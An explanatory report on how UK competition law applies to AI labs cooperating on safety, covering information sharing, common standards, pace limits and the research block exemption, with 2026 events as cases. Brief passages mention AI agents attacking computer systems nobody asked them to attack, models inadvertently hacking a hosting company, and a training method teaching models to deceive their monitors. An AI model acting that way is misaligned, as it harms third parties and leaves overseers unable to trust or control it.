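# UK competition law and cooperation between AI companies on safety

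## What does UK competition law prohibit, and what might AI labs agree?

The Competition Act 1998 is the UK's main competition statute. Its Chapter I prohibition covers anti-competitive agreements between businesses, and its Chapter II prohibition covers abuse of a dominant position. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government department independent of ministers, enforces both.

Chapter I matters to the developers of advanced AI (AI labs) because the largest of them have begun to talk openly about cooperating on safety. Rival labs could warn each other of security flaws, test each other's models, adopt the same safety rules or agree to slow down. These would all be safety agreements, meaning agreements between rival AI labs whose stated aim is to reduce risks from AI. The Act has no special rule for safety agreements, and no UK decision or CMA guidance yet deals with one. Judging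 whether one is lawful therefore means applying general rules that courts developed in cases about beef, medicines and payment cards.

### The elements of the Chapter I prohibition

The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023), or Horizontal Guidance, is the fullest official account of those rules. A horizontal agreement is one between actual or potential competitors. The prohibition covers agreements and concerted practices between undertakings, and decisions by associations of undertakings, if they have the object or effect of appreciably restricting competition in the UK and are capable of affecting trade within the UK. An agreement that appreciably restricts competition in the UK will almost always affect trade there too. The prohibition can also apply to agreements made abroad, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 extended it to more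 of them.

An undertaking is any person or body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form and however it is financed. Anthropic is an undertaking even though it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission written into its charter. A parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one undertaking, so Chapter I does not restrict agreements between Google and Google DeepMind. A trade association, through which firms of the same type represent their interests, is an association of undertakings, and its decisions can breach Chapter I just as a contract between its members can. An industry forum run by AI labs would probably count as an association of undertakings.

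Under competition law, an agreement is any meeting of minds on a plan to cooperate, even without a contract. The law also covers concerted practices, in which firms don't reach an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competing with practical cooperation. For a concerted practice to exist, contact between the firms must lead to some conduct on the market. Suppose two labs discuss their release dates over dinner and promise nothing, but both then delay their launches. They may have engaged in a concerted practice if the conversation explains the delays.

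Two firms are actual competitors if they are active on the same market, as labs that sell chatbots and model access to the same British customers plainly are. A firm is a potential competitor if it has a real and concrete possibility of entering the market within a short period, rather than just a wish to enter. It need not have a finished product, so a lab still training its first commercial model may qualify. The CMA adds that signing an agreement can itself suggest that firms are potential competitors, since they would have had little reason to share out a market or fix a price if they saw no rivalry between them.

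Most of the argument over any safety agreement will concern object and effect. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. The CMA's examples include price fixing, market sharing, bid rigging, limits on output or sales, and payments to a competitor to delay a launch. The exchange of competitively sensitive information, which reduces uncertainty about a rival's plans and can influence how others compete, has also fallen into this class. Courts interpret the class narrowly. They examine the agreement's terms, its aims, and its economic and legal context, including the nature of the product and how the market actually works. The parties may point to benefits for competition if these are demonstrated, significant and specific to the agreement.

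The parties' intentions may count in the assessment, but an agreement can restrict competition by object even when it also has a good aim. The EU's Court of Justice took that view in 2008 of a scheme to reduce overcapacity in the Irish beef industry, and the CMA still cites the judgment.

If an agreement is not harmful by nature, the CMA or a claimant has to show a restriction by effect. They must compare the market with how it would have been without the agreement, and find an appreciable adverse impact, actual or likely, on price, output, quality, variety or innovation. Labs compete largely on how capable their next model is, so an agreement that does not affect prices could still restrict competition between them on innovation. The parties' market power also matters, though the degree required is lower than the dominance that Chapter II requires.

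Two qualifications help cooperative projects. First, an agreement will generally have no restrictive effect if the firms could not have carried out the project independently, unless a less restrictive form of cooperation would have been enough. This reasoning fits mutual testing rather well, because no lab can test a rival's unreleased model without the rival's consent. The second qualification concerns ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that a wider, harmless project needs in order to work. A promise not to use test access to copy the other lab's model might be one, but the CMA requires that the project be impossible without the restriction, not just harder or less profitable.

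Finally, the restriction must be appreciable. The CMA takes into account a European Commission notice under which an agreement between competitors does not appreciably restrict competition if their combined share is no more than 10% of any relevant market. The threshold falls to 5% where networks of similar agreements already restrict the market. Neither threshold applies to restrictions by object, however small the parties. Agreements above the threshold are not presumed illegal but must be assessed individually. An agreement among the leading labs would probably exceed 10% on most plausible definitions of the market, so few of the agreements under discussion could rely on the notice.

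### Penalties, enforcement and the lack of clearance

A prohibited agreement is void, so no party can enforce it in court. A lab that held back a model under a prohibited safety agreement could not sue a rival for breaking the agreement and releasing first. If a court can remove the prohibited terms and leave a workable agreement, the remaining terms may still be enforceable.

The CMA can also impose a fine of up to 10% of the undertaking's worldwide turnover under section 36 of the Act. Because a parent and its subsidiaries form one undertaking, the limit for Google DeepMind would be based on the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet takes in more than $350 billion a year, so the maximum fine would exceed $35 billion, though this does not indicate what the CMA would actually impose. Customers and others who have lost money may claim damages, and individuals can face separate criminal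 liability for some agreements between competitors.

The CMA is the main enforcer, but sector regulators such as Ofcom, for communications, and the Financial Conduct Authority have parallel powers in their own fields. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, hears damages claims and appeals against infringement decisions. The ordinary courts can also rule on Chapter I when it comes up in a dispute.

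Firms cannot remove this risk by asking for permission in advance. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, and the UK ended its own system of notification and clearance the same year. Businesses now assess their own agreements. An agreement that meets the conditions for exemption is lawful without a decision from the CMA, but only for as long as it continues to meet them. Because AI changes quickly, a lab's correct assessment could become wrong within months.

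In its guide *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025), the CMA says that it cannot give legal advice but may step in where uncertainty about the law deters firms from useful collaboration. It invites businesses to send evidence of this, but warns that it is unlikely to be able to act in every case.

Chapter I does not apply to conduct that UK law requires, but the CMA states that encouragement from a public authority is no defence. If a minister or the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, urged labs to coordinate, the labs would still have to comply with Chapter I.

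### The order of analysis

The Horizontal Guidance sets out a sequence, which any lab's lawyers would follow:

1. Does the agreement restrict competition appreciably, by object or by effect?
2. If it does, does a block exemption cover it? A block exemption is an order that automatically exempts a whole category of agreements meeting set conditions. The most relevant one here is the research block exemption, in force since 1 January 2023, which covers certain research and development agreements.
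3. If no block exemption applies, does the agreement meet all the conditions of section 9 of the Act, which broadly require benefits that consumers share and restrictions no wider than necessary?

An agreement that does not restrict competition is lawful without any need to weigh its benefits. Whoever alleges a breach must prove that the agreement restricts competition, whereas a lab that relies on an exemption must prove that it qualifies. A lab would therefore much rather have its agreement found not to restrict competition than have to prove that a safety measure did more good than harm.

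Agreements tend to mix several activities. A contract for joint safety research might include an exchange of test results and a promise to delay release until the work is done. The CMA has separate guidance for different types of cooperation. Where these would give different answers on whether a combined agreement restricts competition by object or by effect, the CMA looks for the agreement's "centre of gravity". It asks where the cooperation started and how far the parties have merged each activity. If joint research is the main activity and the others depend on its success, the research guidance prevails. This test does not widen the block exemptions, which each apply only within their own terms. An exemption in the UK gives no protection under EU or US law.

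### Four kinds of safety agreement

The agreements that labs have made or proposed fall into four kinds, and they carry very different legal risks.

The most familiar kind of agreement is to share safety information, such as reports of vulnerabilities, incidents, attempted misuse or alarming test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* complains that American companies are not working together to stop Chinese labs from extracting and replicating the capabilities of American models, a practice called distillation.

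In joint research and testing, labs develop safety methods together or examine each other's systems. In the summer of 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the results.

Common standards are shared rules about what a lab must do, such as the tests a model must pass before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies made these promises in parallel, at governments' invitation. A standard that rivals wrote and enforced among themselves would more directly raise the question of whether the Chapter I prohibition applies.

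Labs might also agree to pace limits, which pause, delay or cap the development or release of more capable models. The Horizontal Guidance has separate parts on research agreements, information exchange and standards, but none on agreements to slow down. The most similar agreements it covers are limits on output and payments to delay a competing product, both of which it lists as restrictions by object. It is unsettled whether a court would treat a pace limit the same way, but the resemblance explains why the labs talked so much about legal permission when they made their proposals in 2026.

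### The pacing proposals of 2026

That talk began before the summer. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and build its own successor. In it, the institute raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, as competition law is called in the US, might prevent such a pause.

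In September, Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan for putting the idea into practice in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI's growing role in building its own successors had sharply accelerated progress. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which he said showed what could go wrong. He therefore argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps.

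One proposal is for each lab to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic made this commitment on its own, so it involved no agreement with other firms. Another is for labs in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits on the pace of unchecked progress. The last is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Governments negotiating a treaty are not acting as businesses, so this would raise a Chapter I problem only if the labs made side agreements of their own.

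Amodei wrote that some of the forms of coordination between companies that would help most with pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver. According to Constantin's account of the request, governments would need to permit the labs' safety discussions but would not have to join them.

Amodei's rivals responded, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He did not share Amodei's caution about the law. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

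Within the week, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American counterpart of Chapter I. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which could harm paying subscribers. The complaint contains no leaked documents. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response as an acceptance, and claim that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

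A British claimant with the same facts would need to show a meeting of minds, or a concerted practice followed by conduct on the market. Four executives saying within a day that the industry should slow down is weak evidence of either. OpenAI's confirmation that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks is more of a problem for the companies, though much would depend on what they discussed. Sincere safety concerns would not be a complete defence, and the complaint itself does not allege that the concerns are fake.

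The companies approached the US Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which went well beyond the narrow waiver described in the September essay. The Trump administration responded critically, and Law360 reported its response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The criticism is that a slowdown would protect the leading firms from challengers, and a competition authority would start from the same suspicion.

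By November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would make labs assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also limit the speed of development so that AI does not end up building its successors without any human help, and would regulate the pace of frontier progress more generally. Meanwhile, Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework on its own. Legislation and unilateral restraint are both safer under Chapter I than a pact between rivals, because unilateral restraint is not an agreement and a legal duty can take conduct outside the prohibition. The duty must arise under UK law, so an American statute ordering labs to slow down would not qualify.

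If labs set a speed limit among themselves instead, it would be a pace limit. To operate it, they would also have to agree on a common measure of capability and disclose their models' scores, so a single agreement would combine a standard, an exchange of information about capabilities and a restraint on development.

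## When do shared safety information and common standards restrict competition?

Labs can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down, but they can hardly do so without sharing information. UK competition law lets rivals share a good deal. The CMA accepts that exchanges can help firms learn from each other, develop better products and give customers more choice. It objects to exchanges that let a firm know what its rivals are about to do, because each firm must decide its own conduct independently. A firm may watch its competitors and adapt to what they do, but it may not learn their plans from them directly.

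An exchange can also harm firms outside it. The CMA calls this anti-competitive foreclosure. Its example is a database in which financial firms pool information about their customers. The database helps members judge risk and can make it easier to enter the market. But if it covers much of the market and members deny or delay other firms' access, those firms are at a disadvantage. The same could happen to a small lab if the largest labs pooled important safety data and kept it to themselves.

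### What makes information competitively sensitive

Whether information is competitively sensitive depends largely on how much it would help a rival set its own strategy. Prices are the usual example, but information unrelated to price can also be sensitive.

Older information is usually safer to share. In some cases the European Commission treated data about individual firms as historic once it was more than a year old, but the CMA sets no fixed period. It compares the age of the information with the length of the industry's contracts, or with the age of the data that firms use to make decisions. Leading labs release new models every few months, so a test score soon loses its value. But a year-old account of how a lab trains its models might still help a rival if the lab hasn't changed its methods.

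Sharing information is more likely to restrict competition when the information is detailed, especially if a rival can trace it to a particular firm. Totals and averages are normally safer. But in a very tight oligopoly, where a few large firms dominate a stable market, firms may be able to tell even from a combined figure that one of them has departed from a collusive arrangement.

Publishing information helps, but the CMA treats it as genuinely public only if customers and outsiders can get it as easily as the firms exchanging it. The prices on a petrol station's board are public in this sense, but a private feed of every station's prices would not be, even though anyone could in theory drive around the country and collect them. Firms also cannot safely repeat published facts to each other in private, because a rival's confirmation may be more reliable than a public source. In a case about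 nortriptyline, an antidepressant, the Competition Appeal Tribunal found that a supplier restricted competition by object when it told a competitor that its "strategy hasn't changed at all".

Whether sharing information restricts competition depends mainly on what the information reveals about the firms' future conduct. An exchange restricts competition by object if the information is sensitive and could remove uncertainty about when and how the firms will change what they do on the market. Authorities and courts have applied this rule to future prices, production capacity, sales forecasts and a potential entrant's launch plans.

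In one CMA example that is close to the position of AI labs, competitors worried about stricter regulation meet to agree on a lobbying position. They may share historic information about the regulated features of their existing products. If they also discuss products in development, they risk influencing each other's plans. If they reach an understanding that nobody will sell a product that exceeds the legal requirements, they restrict competition by object. Labs lobbying over an AI safety bill would do the same if they agreed not to offer stronger safeguards than the bill required.

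A single disclosure by one firm can be enough to restrict competition. If a competitor knowingly receives sensitive information and stays in the market, the law presumes that it used the information, unless it publicly distances itself or reports the contact to the authorities. The Tribunal upheld a decision against Balmoral Tanks based on one exchange at a meeting in July 2012.

Public statements can also form part of a concerted practice. The CMA gives the example of a chief executive in an industry with a uniform product, who tells investors that the industry needs a price rise and that her company would follow any increase its rivals announced. The CMA would treat this as an invitation to collude, and rivals who responded in kind could infringe Chapter I. It therefore advises firms not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. A lab that publicly offered to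 delay its next model if its rivals delayed theirs would go against this advice, though AI models are less alike than the products in the CMA's example.

The structure of the AI market mostly adds to the risk. Coordination is easier because few labs compete at the frontier and the cost of training a leading model keeps most newcomers out. Rapid innovation makes coordination harder, because firms struggle to sustain collusion when their products keep changing. But exchanging information can restrict competition without producing stable collusion, for example by slowing an expected fall in prices.

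### From vulnerabilities to release dates

The CMA's guidance is general, so any ranking of particular items is an inference from it.

Disclosing a vulnerability carries a low risk of restricting competition. If a lab discovers that a certain kind of prompt defeats the safeguards on several companies' chatbots and warns the others, they learn about a flaw in existing products but nothing about anyone's plans. The CMA takes a relaxed view of a similar exchange, in which social media platforms tell each other about a seller of counterfeit goods so that the seller can't move to another platform. Labs could use the same reasoning to defend warnings about a customer who was trying to build malware.

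Warnings about distillation need more care, because the suspected customer may be a competitor. The CMA mentions anti-competitive action against other competitors as a feature of cartels. Labs could share the technical signs of distillation, but each should decide for itself whether to block an account.

An incident report is usually low risk too, because it describes past events. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on an incident in July, in which its models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other labs can learn from an account of what went wrong and how the company responded. A private version might also name the affected customers or give the date when a corrected model would be ready. Those details would increase the legal risk and do little to prevent another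 accident.

Evaluation results for an unreleased model are far more sensitive. They show how capable a rival's next product is and, if testing is the last step before launch, roughly when to expect it. Anthropic and OpenAI largely avoided this problem in their 2025 tests. The models were already public, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported, so any customer could have tried them. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

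A safety warning is often most useful before a model's release, when the information behind it is most commercially sensitive. A lab could reduce the risk of restricting competition by describing only the hazard. It might warn that a particular training method had taught a model to deceive its monitors, but leave out the model's name, its scores and how close it was to launch.

Sharing training schedules, release dates and compute plans carries the highest risk of restricting competition. A lab that knows a rival's release date can safely postpone its own launch or a price cut, and it can estimate that date from the rival's training schedule. Compute, the computing power available to a lab, is like production capacity in other industries because it limits the size of the models the lab can train and the number of customers it can serve. The CMA regards recent information about spare capacity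 as particularly likely to reveal what a firm will do next.

Few safety warnings need to include any of this information. Labs that had agreed to a pace limit might want it so they could check that the others were complying. But cartels also rely on monitoring, and the CMA would assess the exchange of information together with the agreement it supported.

A legal duty to share information would protect labs only when they share what it requires. The CMA gives the example of a regulation that makes firms exchange data to reduce animal testing. If the regulation leaves firms some choice over how they comply, Chapter I still applies to those choices. A UK law on incident reporting would therefore cover the reports it required, but not any commercial details that labs added.

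### Exchange through a third party

Labs can't avoid the prohibition by passing information through an intermediary, such as a trade association, a shared supplier, a software tool or an outside evaluator that tests models for several labs. The CMA calls an arrangement "hub-and-spoke" when a common contact relays information between competitors.

Liability depends largely on what each party knew. Suppose Lab A gives its launch plans to an evaluator, who passes them to Lab B:

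- Lab A may infringe Chapter I if it intended or agreed to the disclosure. It may also infringe if it could reasonably have foreseen that the evaluator would pass the plans on for an anti-competitive purpose, and accepted that risk.
- Lab B may infringe if it knew of that purpose and meant to contribute to it. If it read the plans, the law presumes that it took them into account.
- The evaluator may be liable if it knowingly helped, even though it sells no AI models itself.

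If the evaluator leaked the plans without telling Lab A, and Lab A had no reason to expect the leak, Lab A would not be liable. A strict confidentiality clause would help Lab A show that it had no reason to expect one.

The CMA is investigating Hilton, IHG, Marriott and CoStar, which owns the hotel data service STR, over a suspected indirect exchange of information. It formally opened the case on 24 February 2026, according to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), and announced it in March. Reuters' *UK watchdog probing Hilton, IHG, Marriott, CoStar for data sharing* (2026) reported that CoStar and IHG said they would cooperate.

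STR supplies hotels with occupancy rates, average room rates, revenue per available room and data on future demand, according to the law firm Knights' *CMA investigation into hotel data sharing*. The CMA is examining whether the hotel groups used the service to share competitively sensitive information, which could help them predict each other's behaviour and coordinate.

The case matters to AI labs because STR already has two features that ought to reduce the risk. It belongs to a company outside the hotel groups, and it has collected and anonymised hotel data for more than 25 years, according to Watson Farley & Williams' *UK CMA investigation into collusion by hotel chains* (2026). In a simpler example in the Horizontal Guidance, luxury hotels in one city directly swap their own occupancy and revenue figures for no legitimate reason, which the CMA considers likely to be a restriction by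 object. A decision against the users of STR would go further and make anonymisation by an outside company look like a weaker protection.

There may never be such a decision. The CMA has not yet taken a view on whether it has enough evidence to issue a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case. The current phase of the investigation will probably last until January 2027, according to Knights.

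### How labs can reduce the risk

The CMA encourages firms to control who sees information and how they use it. Firms can, for example, appoint a trustee, an independent third party that collects sensitive information and passes on only what the project needs. An auditor, a specialist evaluator or perhaps the AI Security Institute could fill this role for labs.

A firm can also set up a clean team, a restricted group that takes no part in its commercial operations and has strict duties of confidentiality. A lab might form one from safety researchers who have no say over products or pricing. This would be difficult if its safety researchers also helped decide when a model was ready for release.

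Aggregation hides individual figures, but works poorly in a small group. If two labs publish their combined compute, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. With four labs, each learns only the other three's combined compute, though it may guess their individual figures if it knows that one of the three is much larger than the other two.

The CMA combines several safeguards in an example about shortages of essential medical products. A trade association wants to help producers increase supply. A consultancy collects each producer's data under a non-disclosure agreement and returns only aggregated results. The producers share further sensitive information only if they can't achieve their aim without it. They keep records, avoid discussing prices and end the project when the threat of shortages is no longer urgent. Any manufacturer of the product can take part, including non-members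 of the association. An AI safety scheme designed this way would give small labs the same warnings as large ones.

The CMA suggests that companies check the agenda before a meeting, bring a competition lawyer and keep accurate minutes. If somebody mentions an unannounced release date, the others should object at once and ask to change the subject. If the discussion continues, they should leave and make sure everyone knows why.

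The table applies these safeguards to each kind of information.

| Information | Likely risk if labs share it directly | Safer approach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed vulnerability | Low | Send the technical details and any fix to every affected developer |
| Incident report | Low, if it covers only past events | Remove customers' names and product plans |
| Results for an unreleased model | High | Describe the hazard alone, or send the results to a trustee |
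| Training schedule | Very high | Keep it private, or give it only to a trustee that needs it to arrange tests |
| Release date | Very high | Announce it to customers once the decision is firm |
| Compute plans | Very high | Publish old, combined figures, if the group is large enough to hide each lab's share |

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The joint statement about a security discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI issued on 5 December 2026 is a useful test of these rules. The analysis below is not a finding by any court or authority.

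According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards without these weaknesses, by the first half of 2027 rather than in several years. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

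The weaknesses themselves are unlikely to be competitively sensitive, because they are in mathematics that the whole internet relies on and reveal nothing about either company's commercial plans. The fact that unreleased models helped find them is more revealing, but the companies have now made it public.

Any problem would more likely come from what the companies told each other before making a joint statement. They must have shared some information to write it. If that included their methods or discovery dates, each could have learned how advanced the other's next model was. The public record doesn't show whether it did. The US government's involvement would not be a defence under UK law if it only encouraged them to talk.

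The shared migration date looks harmless because Anthropic and OpenAI are both bringing the work forward, and the statement doesn't stop either from finishing earlier. Labs compete on security, among other qualities, so agreeing on a date could in principle count as coordination. An agreement not to migrate before 2027 would be much harder to defend.

Both companies have promised to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and are adding safeguards to do so. If each company decided this alone, there was no agreement to restrict competition, but if they decided it together, rivals agreed to withhold a capability from customers, some of whom may be legitimate security researchers. The companies could reply that the restriction is narrow and prevents serious harm, but they might need the section 9 exemption to rely on that benefit.

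Other labs don't have access to what Anthropic and OpenAI found, which could raise a foreclosure concern. The concern is weak because the US National Security Agency has published the steps organisations should take to protect themselves, and rivals can follow those steps without knowing exactly what the two labs found.

### Common safety standards

The law is more lenient toward standards. The CMA says they generally increase competition and can improve quality and security. It has three main concerns: firms might use standard-setting meetings to collude, a standard might shut out better technology, and some firms might be unable to use the standard. An agreement that uses a standard as part of a wider plan to exclude competitors restricts competition by object. For example, a manufacturers' association would do this if it set a standard and then pressed other firms not to sell products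 that failed to meet it.

The CMA offers what it calls a soft safe harbour. A standard will normally fall outside Chapter I if it meets these conditions:

- All competitors in the affected markets can take part in developing it, under objective and fair voting rules.
- The process is transparent, so outsiders can follow planned, current and finished work.
- Nobody has to comply with it.
- Everyone can get access to it, including any essential patents, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

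A standard that misses one of these conditions isn't automatically unlawful, but the companies setting it must assess its effects themselves. They may have good reasons to limit participation, for instance if they could not otherwise have agreed on a standard. A few labs could also write a first draft quickly, as long as they let competitors take part at the major milestones. Consulting companies that are left out reduces the risk further.

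The condition that adoption be voluntary is the hardest to reconcile with AI safety, because the least careful lab can ignore a voluntary standard. But the CMA warns that binding members to make only compliant products significantly increases the risk of restricting competition, and may even restrict it by object. It adds that making a standard compulsory for an industry is in principle not indispensable, which would count against labs claiming the section 9 exemption. A certification mark would carry less legal risk, because labs could choose whether to seek it and customers could decide how much it mattered to them.

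### A safety test that small labs cannot afford

Suppose the four largest labs develop a test for dangerous capabilities. They agree not to release any model until it passes, and appoint one company to run the test for £2 million per model. A small lab wants to sell a competing model but cannot afford the test.

The promise not to release untested models takes the agreement outside the soft safe harbour, whatever the test costs. The effect on the small lab depends on whether it can sell its model without passing the test. If customers trust several tests, the small lab can choose another. But if business customers and cloud providers all insist on this one, it has become a de facto industry standard, and the fee may keep the small lab out of the market.

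A high certification fee can be lawful. The CMA says the fee should be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of the testing, and testing an advanced model thoroughly may be expensive. But the CMA also warns against rules that fall disproportionately on one type of firm, so charging every firm the same fee would not guarantee that the fee is lawful.

The labs would need to show that the test had to be designed this way. In one of the CMA's examples, an industry body writes a safety standard that a new entrant's product can't meet, even though the product performs just as well. The body has no objective reason for setting the standard this way, so it is likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for exemption. The four labs would be in a similar position if their test required costly internal systems when a small lab could prove the same level of safety more cheaply. They would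 have a better case if cheaper tests missed real dangers.

Appointing a single testing company also shuts out other testers. The CMA accepts that exclusivity may be justified for a limited period, for example so that the tester can recover large start-up costs. After that, the labs should let other qualified testers compete. They should also consider accepting equivalent evidence from other systems. In a Dutch case about crane hire, the European Commission similarly suggested that a certification scheme might not restrict competition if it was open, independent and transparent and accepted equivalent guarantees.

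The labs could also limit the test to models above a certain level of capability, so that small labs with models below that level would not have to pay for testing.

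## Does the research block exemption cover joint safety work?

Some joint research between labs is lawful without anyone weighing its benefits against its harms. According to *Collaborating with other businesses*, firms that meet every condition of a block exemption can be confident they are following the law. The conditions of the research block exemption are in the UK Government's *Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022*. Part 4 of the CMA's Horizontal Guidance explains the Order, but none of its examples involves AI.

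Two invented projects show how the conditions might work:

- **The interpretability project.** Three leading labs fund a joint team of their own researchers to study how a model's internal workings produce its answers, which is known as interpretability research. The team publishes its findings and code. Each lab keeps its own interpretability researchers and uses the results as it likes.
- **The testing pact.** The same three labs test each other's unreleased models for dangerous behaviour. They also suspect that a promising training method teaches models to hide what they are doing, so each lab promises not to pursue it alone.

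### Joint research that needs no exemption

An agreement needs an exemption only if it restricts competition, and a good deal of joint safety research probably doesn't. The CMA says that cooperation on basic research generally falls outside Chapter I. It defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work aimed mainly at new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena. Much interpretability research fits that definition, but building tools to make a particular product more reliable fits it less well.

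Research agreements also generally have no restrictive effect if the parties don't jointly license, produce or market the results. The exception is an agreement that appreciably reduces competition in innovation. The three labs in the interpretability project keep their own researchers, so the project seems unlikely to do this. It could if two of them closed their teams and relied on the joint one.

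The rule that protects projects firms could not carry out alone also applies to joint research, because working together on such projects does not reduce the number of research efforts. A small lab without enough computing power could rely on the rule for interpretability work, but three of the richest labs could not. The rule suits the testing half of the pact, but not the promise about the training method, because each lab could pursue that method alone.

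Labs could also sign a general statement of intent with little risk. In one CMA example, three leading renewable energy companies sign a memorandum that sets a common research agenda and rules for running future projects. The memorandum doesn't restrict competition, because it commits nobody to a specific project. It also isn't a research agreement under the order, and the companies must assess each later project separately.

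An agreement described as research may still restrict competition by object if its main purpose is to limit technical development, for instance by delaying a product launch.

### What the order counts as research

The order defines research and development broadly, to include systematic study, experiments, technical testing of products, and setting up the facilities for any of these. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways labs might work together on safety. Several would qualify, including testing each other's models, pooling computing power for safety work, and jointly building models to use in evaluations. The paper also lists an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold, which the order's definition does not cover.

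Research is joint if the parties use a joint team, appoint a third party together, or divide the work among themselves. Both the interpretability project and the mutual tests meet this definition. The order less clearly covers the promise about the training method, because it applies to agreements on the conditions under which firms pursue research together. If the labs study the method in a shared, secure facility and promise not to experiment with it elsewhere in the meantime, the promise is arguably one of those conditions. If they only agree that nobody will study it, there is no joint research, so the promise can't be one of its conditions.

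### Access to results and know-how

The agreement must give every party the right to use the final results for further research and commercially, as soon as reasonably practicable. Publishing the results may not be enough, because a paper can describe a method without licensing the patent on it. The interpretability project therefore needs a clause granting those rights. The parties may charge each other for access, but not so much that they effectively prevent it. Universities and research institutes can agree to use the results only for further research.

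The order requires that all three labs in the testing pact have access to the final results. This conflicts with the usual safeguards for competitively sensitive information, because a cautious lawyer would send the results for unreleased models to a trustee. The labs might avoid the conflict by treating each model's scores as interim data and defining the final results as the test methods and a description of the hazards found. The order leaves unclear how much freedom they have to make that distinction.

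If the parties will use the results separately, each must also give the others access to any existing know-how they need to use the results. If the interpretability team's method worked only with one lab's unpublished software, that lab would have to let the others use the software, though it could charge a reasonable fee. Under the testing pact, the duty might extend to a lab's private collection of tests. Before signing, labs should therefore work out what they might have to share.

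The parties may exploit the results jointly, for example by selling a safety tool together, only if the results are indispensable to the product and are either know-how or protected by intellectual property rights. If one party makes the product for all of them, it must usually supply the others.

### The 25% ceiling and the problem of defining a market

If two or more of the parties are competitors, their combined share of any relevant market must not exceed 25% when they sign the agreement. Parties count as competitors if they supply products that the research could improve, substitute or replace, or would be likely to supply such products within three years. Three labs with shares of 14%, 9% and 5% would exceed the limit with a combined 28%, but an agreement between only the larger two would meet it with 23%.

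The parties normally measure their shares by the value of sales in the previous calendar year, and include the sales of parents and subsidiaries. If that year was unrepresentative, they use an average of three years. In a market growing as fast as AI, an average could badly understate the position of a lab that had hardly any customers three years ago.

Deciding which market to measure is harder. Labs give away much of their safety research, so that research has no sales value. The order allows the use of other reliable information, including research spending, but somebody would have to decide which spending counts, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more useful.

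Measuring safety research alone may not be enough, because the order also covers products that the research could improve and treats any product made with the resulting technology as a product of the agreement. If the labs used the new interpretability method to build better chatbots, they would have to count their share of the market for existing chatbots. That market might include every paid AI model or only the most capable ones, and there could be separate markets for coding tools and for access sold to businesses. A share above 25% in any one of these markets, however narrow, is enough to fail the market share test. Market shares based on sales also leave out models that developers release for free, even if customers treat them as alternatives.

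Exceeding the market share ceiling doesn't make an agreement unlawful. In another CMA example, two makers of a vehicle component, with shares of 15% and 20%, combine their research to improve it. Their combined share is too high for the block exemption. But the CMA thinks the agreement is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably, because three other significant manufacturers compete with them, products last only three to five years, and the two firms will go on selling separately. Labs that kept their products separate could make a similar argument if enough strong rivals remained.

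### Firms that compete in innovation

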